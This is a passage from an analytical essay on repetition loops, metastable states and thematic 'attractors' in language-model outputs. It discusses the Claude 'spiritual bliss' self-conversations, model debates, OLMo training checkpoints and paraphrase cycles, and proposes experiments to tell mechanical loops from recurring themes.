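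This proves that a cycle must eventually occur, but it could take too long for anyone to observe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts. If each context led to a randomly chosen next one, the first repeat would typically come after about 1.25 times the square root of the number of contexts, which is about 63,000 steps for a two-token window and about 10²³⁵⁰ for a 1,000-token window.

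Yet small base models often loop within a few hundred tokens. Self-reinforcement can explain loops that come this early, but the finite number of contexts can't. The number of contexts matters more when the window is very short, such as the two-token window in Vera Zúñiga's census.

In ordinary use, the context grows throughout a reply instead of sliding as a fixed-length window, so the full context never repeats. Even in a verbatim loop, only the generated tokens repeat.

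### Lingering without being trapped

With sampling, the next context depends on the current one and on chance, which makes the process a *Markov chain*. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that a model with a finite window has a unique *stationary distribution*, which gives the share of time the model spends in each context over the long run, regardless of where it starts. Plain sampling can in principle take a model from any full context to any other.

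This rules out a permanent loop, but a loop can still last a very long time. Suppose that ordinary text has a 1 in 10,000 chance per token of falling into a loop, and that the loop has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per token of breaking. In the long run, the model spends 99% of its time looping. But 74% of 3,000-token answers would never enter the loop, so the stationary distribution is a poor guide to texts of normal length. Physicists call a region that holds a process for a long but finite time *metastable*, a term that describes many sampled loops better than "attractor" does. Truncation can make such a loop permanent by leaving only the token that continues it at every position.

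In an informal experiment, SmolLM-135M, a very small model, was fed its own output for 100,000 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. With a 64-token window, it kept escaping repetitive stretches, but with a 256-token window, its entropy fell almost to zero by about token 15,000 and didn't recover. A longer window holds more copies of a repeated phrase, so this result fits self-reinforcement.

### What the word "attractor" adds

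Calling an output an attractor means claiming that the process reaches it from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. Researchers can test both claims, and without those tests the word means little more than "common output". *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that prompts for sustained self-reference led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe subjective experience in similar terms, and called this an attractor state. But the prompts put the models in that state directly, so the similar answers don't show that the models would reach it from other kinds of prompt.

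The theory can also suggest new measurements. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, describe degeneration as a collapse onto an attractor with fewer dimensions. At each position in a text, they list the logarithms of the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. They then count how often two positions have nearly the same list. If S(ε) is the share of pairs whose lists are within a distance ε of each other, the *correlation dimension* d is the exponent in

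$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{d}$$

for small distances. Halving the distance divides the number of close pairs by 2 if the points lie along a line and by 4 if they fill a flat surface. For articles from a philosophy encyclopedia, d was around 6.5, so halving the distance divides the number by about 90. For explicitly repetitive text it was 1.83.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii also had GPT-4o write normal answers to 20 questions and deliberately bad ones, then measured them all with another model.

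| Text | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.8 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.3 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.2 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.2 |

All three kinds of bad text had a lower dimension than normal text, while perplexity was higher in some cases and lower in others. But GPT-4o wrote these texts on request, and real failures may look different. Randomly shuffled words are also incoherent, yet they have a dimension above ten. Dimension was also low when models processed a list of obscure scholars whose names they couldn't recall, so a low value doesn't identify the fault.

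Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe the collapse as generally irreversible, by analogy with chaotic systems. Their measurements don't test this, and models do leave loops when someone deletes the repeated text or penalizes its tokens.

### Telling a loop from a theme

A *mechanical loop* consists of repeated tokens, so a program can detect one without interpreting the text. In *thematic convergence*, generated text returns to the same subject or tone in new words. Staying on a subject the user chose doesn't count, so evidence of thematic convergence has to come from conversations that start differently and end alike. An agent that keeps returning to its own ideas about a problem may be converging in this sense, but a single run isn't enough to establish that.

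Five changes to the set-up should affect mechanical loops and recurring themes differently. The last column shows which changes researchers have tried on conversations between models. They have tried most of the five on mechanical loops, though the closest they have come to introducing a new topic is deleting the repeated copies.

| Change | Expected with a mechanical loop | Expected with a theme | Tried on conversations? |
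|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | A different loop, or none | The same theme in new words | Yes |
| Higher temperature | Fewer loops | The theme persists until the text breaks down | Apparently not |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | The loop usually breaks | The theme continues in other words | Apparently not |
| New topic | The old loop stops, and another may start | The conversation drifts back to the theme | Only at the start |
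| Different model | Many models loop, on words that depend on the prompt | The theme depends on the model's training | Yes |

The seed test works only with sampling. Raising the temperature is also a limited test, because a strongly locked loop can survive some increase too. The most informative experiment still missing is probably to introduce a new topic mid-conversation, because it is the only one of the five tests that disturbs a theme after it has formed.

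### Two copies of one model in conversation

The best-known example of thematic convergence comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other and told them, for instance, that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts Anthropic analysed, an average of 96 times in each.

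Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role. These tests are better evidence of an attractor than the open-ended conversations, because those all began with a similar invitation to talk about anything.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models and 60-message conversations. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual or symbolic phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The prompt again offered complete freedom, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the phases using a scheme other researchers had designed around spiritual bliss, which may have made the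 models look more alike than they were.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue, not the characteristics of a particular model. The three exceptions and the variation between versions of Claude count against that. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests by Anthropic, gives the most common main topic in 200 conversations per model. It was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (72%) and Opus 4 (35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, it was uncertainty (50%). According to Section 7 of the summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, not in bliss or strings of emojis.

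### Endpoints specific to each model

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in a more structured setting. Two copies of a model debated for 20 turns, one supporting a controversial proposal and the other opposing it. The experiment covered 20 topics and seven models, plus shorter debates by an eighth. Ko and Geiping turned each response into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mostly style. The debates began in a shared region of the embedding space, then each model moved toward its own area.

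The endpoints stayed specific to each model when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates ended in similar places with three different seeds. These reruns are more convincing than Ko and Geiping's separation score. The score divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the average squared distance of its own endpoints from their centre. The distance between two groups includes the spread within both, so the score exceeds one, which they treat as a sign of separation, even if the groups have the same centre. Two fully overlapping groups with equal spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

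Ko and Geiping removed the topic, so their results are more about how the models talked than what they talked about. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the debate itself, Grok 4.1 kept arguing, and Nvidia's Nemotron agreed forcefully.

When two different models debated, their endpoints were 23.6% closer together on average than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano was influenced more than Claude Haiku. On a scale where 0 is the model's own endpoint when it debates itself and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. A different partner is a large and constant disturbance, so GPT-4.1 nano might still recover from a brief one, but its usual endpoint evidently depends on debating itself.

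In an informal experiment from February 2026, models talked to themselves for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and frameworks, while Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 examined its own honesty and then wound the conversation down.

The researcher then told GPT-5.2 not to design frameworks, number its versions or use structured formats. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the model had produced a branching decision system in ordinary prose. The habit had persisted without its usual vocabulary, in what seems to be the closest anyone has come to the penalty test. Giving the model a concrete topic changed what it discussed more than how it discussed it. With the same instructions and climbing as the subject, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing in all three runs, but it analysed each move like an engineer looking for a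 fault.

### From verbatim loops to calm in OLMo

The same experiment included OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers have released *checkpoints*, copies saved during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a conversational habit appears. Training had three stages: supervised training on example responses, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning. The researcher generally ran five conversations per checkpoint.

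| Checkpoint | Typical conversation |
|---|---|
| Supervised training, step 1,000 | Identical lists of what an assistant can do, with a growing chain of postscripts |
| Supervised training, step 6,000 | The same paragraphs back and forth, word for word, in every run |
| After preference training | Varied content, such as a programming tutorial and a fantasy story that moved forward |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 50 and 500 | Detailed discussions of physics, gene editing and deep-sea animals |
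| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Calm, meditative exchanges about listening and waiting in four of five runs |

The early checkpoints produced mechanical loops, and compression ratios for the transcripts were generally much higher than for those of leading commercial models. The late checkpoint's conversations converged on a calm mood. Conversations from the checkpoints in between were the most varied, so the change from loops to calm was not simply gradual.

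This is weak evidence for any general account of training. Five runs is a small sample, and the researcher tested two separately trained versions of OLMo, so the table doesn't necessarily show one continuous history. The final released models also had no consistent theme. Some of their conversations were meditative, others kept to a subject, and others got stuck in repeated goodbyes.

### Cases that fit neither definition neatly

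In one of OLMo's farewell loops, two copies of the model wished each other calm harbours, kind tides and guiding stars. No message repeated an earlier one verbatim, but the messages reused the same images and much of the same sentence structure, which copying from the context could explain. A token penalty would help to distinguish copying from a recurring theme. If the model kept saying goodbye without harbours or stars, the farewell itself would be the stable part.

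A theme can also become a mechanical loop. In one conversation about climbing, two copies of GPT-5.2 discussed why gyms grade routes differently, then polished a one-line summary, and finally sent each other the same line again and again. Once messages are short and nearly alike, they are easy to copy.

Spiritual bliss conversations often end in repetition. One of Anthropic's transcripts contains 2,725 spiral emojis, which a loop detector would flag. A simple explanation is that the theme determines which symbols the models use, and self-reinforcement then keeps them repeating. The models can sometimes break out of such a loop. In the February experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 exchanged several blank messages before one remarked that the silence had become a loop, and they said goodbye again.

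The set-up probably contributes to these endings, because the models must keep sending messages even when they have nothing left to add. When Anthropic let the copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual talk, emojis or silence. Being unable to leave therefore doesn't explain why the models discuss consciousness, though it may partly explain the later symbols.

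Repeated paraphrasing produces a different kind of cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text and then their own output, for 15 rounds. The outputs soon began to alternate between two forms. In one example about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini switched between calling the filibuster a "safeguard" and a "protection", with small changes elsewhere in the sentence.

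They measured the alternation by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d(x_1, x_3) + d(x_2, x_4) + \dots + d(x_{n-2}, x_n)}{n-2}$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outputs of the n rounds, and d is the *edit distance*, the share of one text that must change to turn it into the other. Perfect alternation gives τ = 1. For English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B among the models with the clearest results.

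Wang and colleagues ran several tests that have not been run on conversations. Raising the temperature made the texts differ more, but the alternation continued until the texts became nonsense. It also continued when the prompt was changed at random and when the researchers switched between four models. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. So the alternation meets both conditions for an attractor better than most conversational themes do, at least for small disturbances.

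The model sees only the latest version, so copying from the context can't explain this. More likely, it returns to the version before that because the task requires different words with the same meaning, and that earlier version is already a probable text that meets both requirements. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the earlier version and asked it to avoid both, it cycled among three forms instead of two.

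Their default method also made convergence more likely, because it generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable. Choosing one at random instead weakened the alternation.

The cycle isn't strictly a mechanical loop, because the wording often varies slightly. It also isn't thematic convergence, because the task fixes the meaning and each starting text has its own pair of forms.

### A return to the base model, or an amplified character?

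One explanation for these themes is that a long conversation between two models is so unlike normal use that the effects of assistant training fade. The model would then behave more like a base model, which is prone to repetition. The researcher who ran the OLMo experiment suggested this explanation, noting that the earliest checkpoints repeated themselves much as a base model does.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. The models scored lower than people on all four scales, but their answers moved closer to the human range after they talked with themselves. The one base model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, was already within or close to that range, and its instruction-tuned version scored lower on three of the four scales. The shift could therefore be a partial return to the base model's behavior. But a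 short prompt about mindfulness and compassion also raised some of the scores, so warm, spiritual text in the context may be enough to cause the shift.

The rival explanation is that conversation amplifies a character that training produced. Scott Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, argues that training Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious gave it a slight leaning towards spiritual subjects. The leaning doesn't show when a user asks about flatworm genetics, but it grows when two copies of Claude keep responding to each other. He compares this with asking an image generator to reproduce a picture hundreds of times, so that a bias too small to notice in one copy eventually dominates the image.

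Suppose each turn keeps a share r of the previous turn's spiritual tilt and adds a small amount a. The tilt then moves towards

$$\frac{a}{1-r}$$

With a = 0.01, a user who keeps changing the subject might hold r at 0.5, which gives a final tilt of only 0.02. If another copy of the model replaces the user and keeps most of the tilt, so that r is 0.98, the tilt approaches 0.5 and reaches about 0.23 after 30 turns. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small bias that is negligible with a user can become dominant when the model talks to a copy of itself. The process also has an attractor in the exact sense, and its rule has the same form as halving a number and adding 1.

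Amplification explains more of the evidence about which themes appear than a return to base-model repetition does. It predicts that themes will differ between models and change when a developer changes its training, as they do across versions of Claude. A return to base-model repetition would more naturally produce loops on whatever words were already in the conversation. That explanation is especially hard to reconcile with OLMo, where the calm exchanges became common late in reinforcement learning.

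Amplification doesn't explain everything either. Alexander's account concerns Claude's character, but models from three other developers also reached the spiritual phases. Those models may have characters similar to Claude's because developers train assistants in similar ways, or because text written by one chatbot ends up in the training data of another. A growing interest in spirituality also doesn't explain why the messages shrink to a single symbol. Copying short messages in a conversation that neither side can leave explains that stage better.

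Two experiments could test the roles of assistant training and amplification. Researchers could give a base model many different openings of a conversation between two AI systems, have it write both sides, and compare the endings with those from its instruction-tuned version. If the base model reached the same theme about as often, assistant training would not be the main cause. They could also train copies of one model to have different mild interests, such as gardening or chess, and let each copy talk to itself. If amplification occurs, most of the conversations should end on the interest that the copy was trained to have.
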